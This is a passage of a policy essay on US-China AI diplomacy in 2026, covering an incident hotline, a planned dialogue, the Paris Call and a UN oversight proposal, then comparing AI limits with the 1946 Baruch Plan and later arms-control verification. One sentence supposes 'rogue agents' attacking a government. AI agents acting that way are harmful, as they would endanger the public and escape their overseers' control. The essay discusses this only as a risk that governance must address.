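China reacted to Amodei's September essay within two days. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Both objected to the chip restrictions, which Amodei had put in the same plan as a slowdown, but said little about the slowdown itself.

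Diplomats meanwhile made some progress. On September 21, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described talks between the two governments as candid and constructive. At the end of Xi's state visit that week, both governments announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). But the summit produced no formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

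An incident hotline is useful because a government under attack by rogue agents may otherwise blame its rival. But by mid-November neither the U.S. nor China had said publicly who would staff their hotline or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). A government also can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. Australia learned of the June breach of its Medicare portal only in September, and OpenAI could be just as slow to tell Washington about an attack on China.

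On November 10, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Days later, as Trump left for his next meeting with Xi, the US government issued its rule on overseas data centres. Bessent's department had written the rule with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

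Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 despite the rule and, by Bessent's account, agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. This broadens Xi's agreement with Joe Biden two years earlier that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. It doesn't require either country to slow down. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggests discussing a harder subject, what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

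Other efforts include more countries but have less force. OpenAI has called for an international body to coordinate work on AI safety, much as Altman and two colleagues did in 2023. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, so the Paris Call does little to restrain the most important rivalry.

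Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The Toda Peace Institute wants the UN to go further and give an international body the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Countries that build no frontier models would share the harm from a catastrophe, so they have a strong claim to be heard. But an international body could inspect American and Chinese data centres only if both governments consented.

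### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 some of the people who had built the atomic bomb proposed giving control of it to an international body. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led a committee on the subject. A panel under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, did most of the work. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, was the panel's most influential member.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report, published in March 1946, proposed that an international authority own or control the world's uranium mines and run all dangerous nuclear plants. Countries could still do safer work, such as research, under licence. The report rejected a ban enforced only by inspectors because a plant that makes fuel for reactors can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what its owners intended. Under the proposed system, if a country built its own dangerous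 plant or seized one, that alone would show it had broken the agreement, and others would have time to respond before it had a bomb.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. America would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days after Baruch's speech in June, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing ones first, and setting up controls later. In July, America tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan on December 31 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

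Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have opened their country to inspection and given up their own bomb project while America still had a monopoly. Under Gromyko's, America would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing. Better drafting might not have helped, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb and probably wouldn't have given it up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

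Amodei's proposal has a similar problem with the order of steps. He asks China to accept limits on AI while America keeps its lead and its chip restrictions. China would probably want the restrictions lifted first, and America would want to see inspections working before lifting them. The two could trade in small steps, a few chips for a few inspections, so that neither would lose much if the other cheated.

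Later arms agreements succeeded because they had narrower aims and more verification. The 1963 test ban covered explosions in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from outside, but left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. In 1972 the superpowers limited missile launchers, which they could count by satellite, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. In 1987, 41 years after Baruch's speech, they accepted extensive on-site inspections in a treaty under which they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

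The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. A laboratory making vaccines can look much like one making weapons, and a data centre doing permitted work can look much like one doing banned work. An AI treaty without inspections could therefore fail in the same way.
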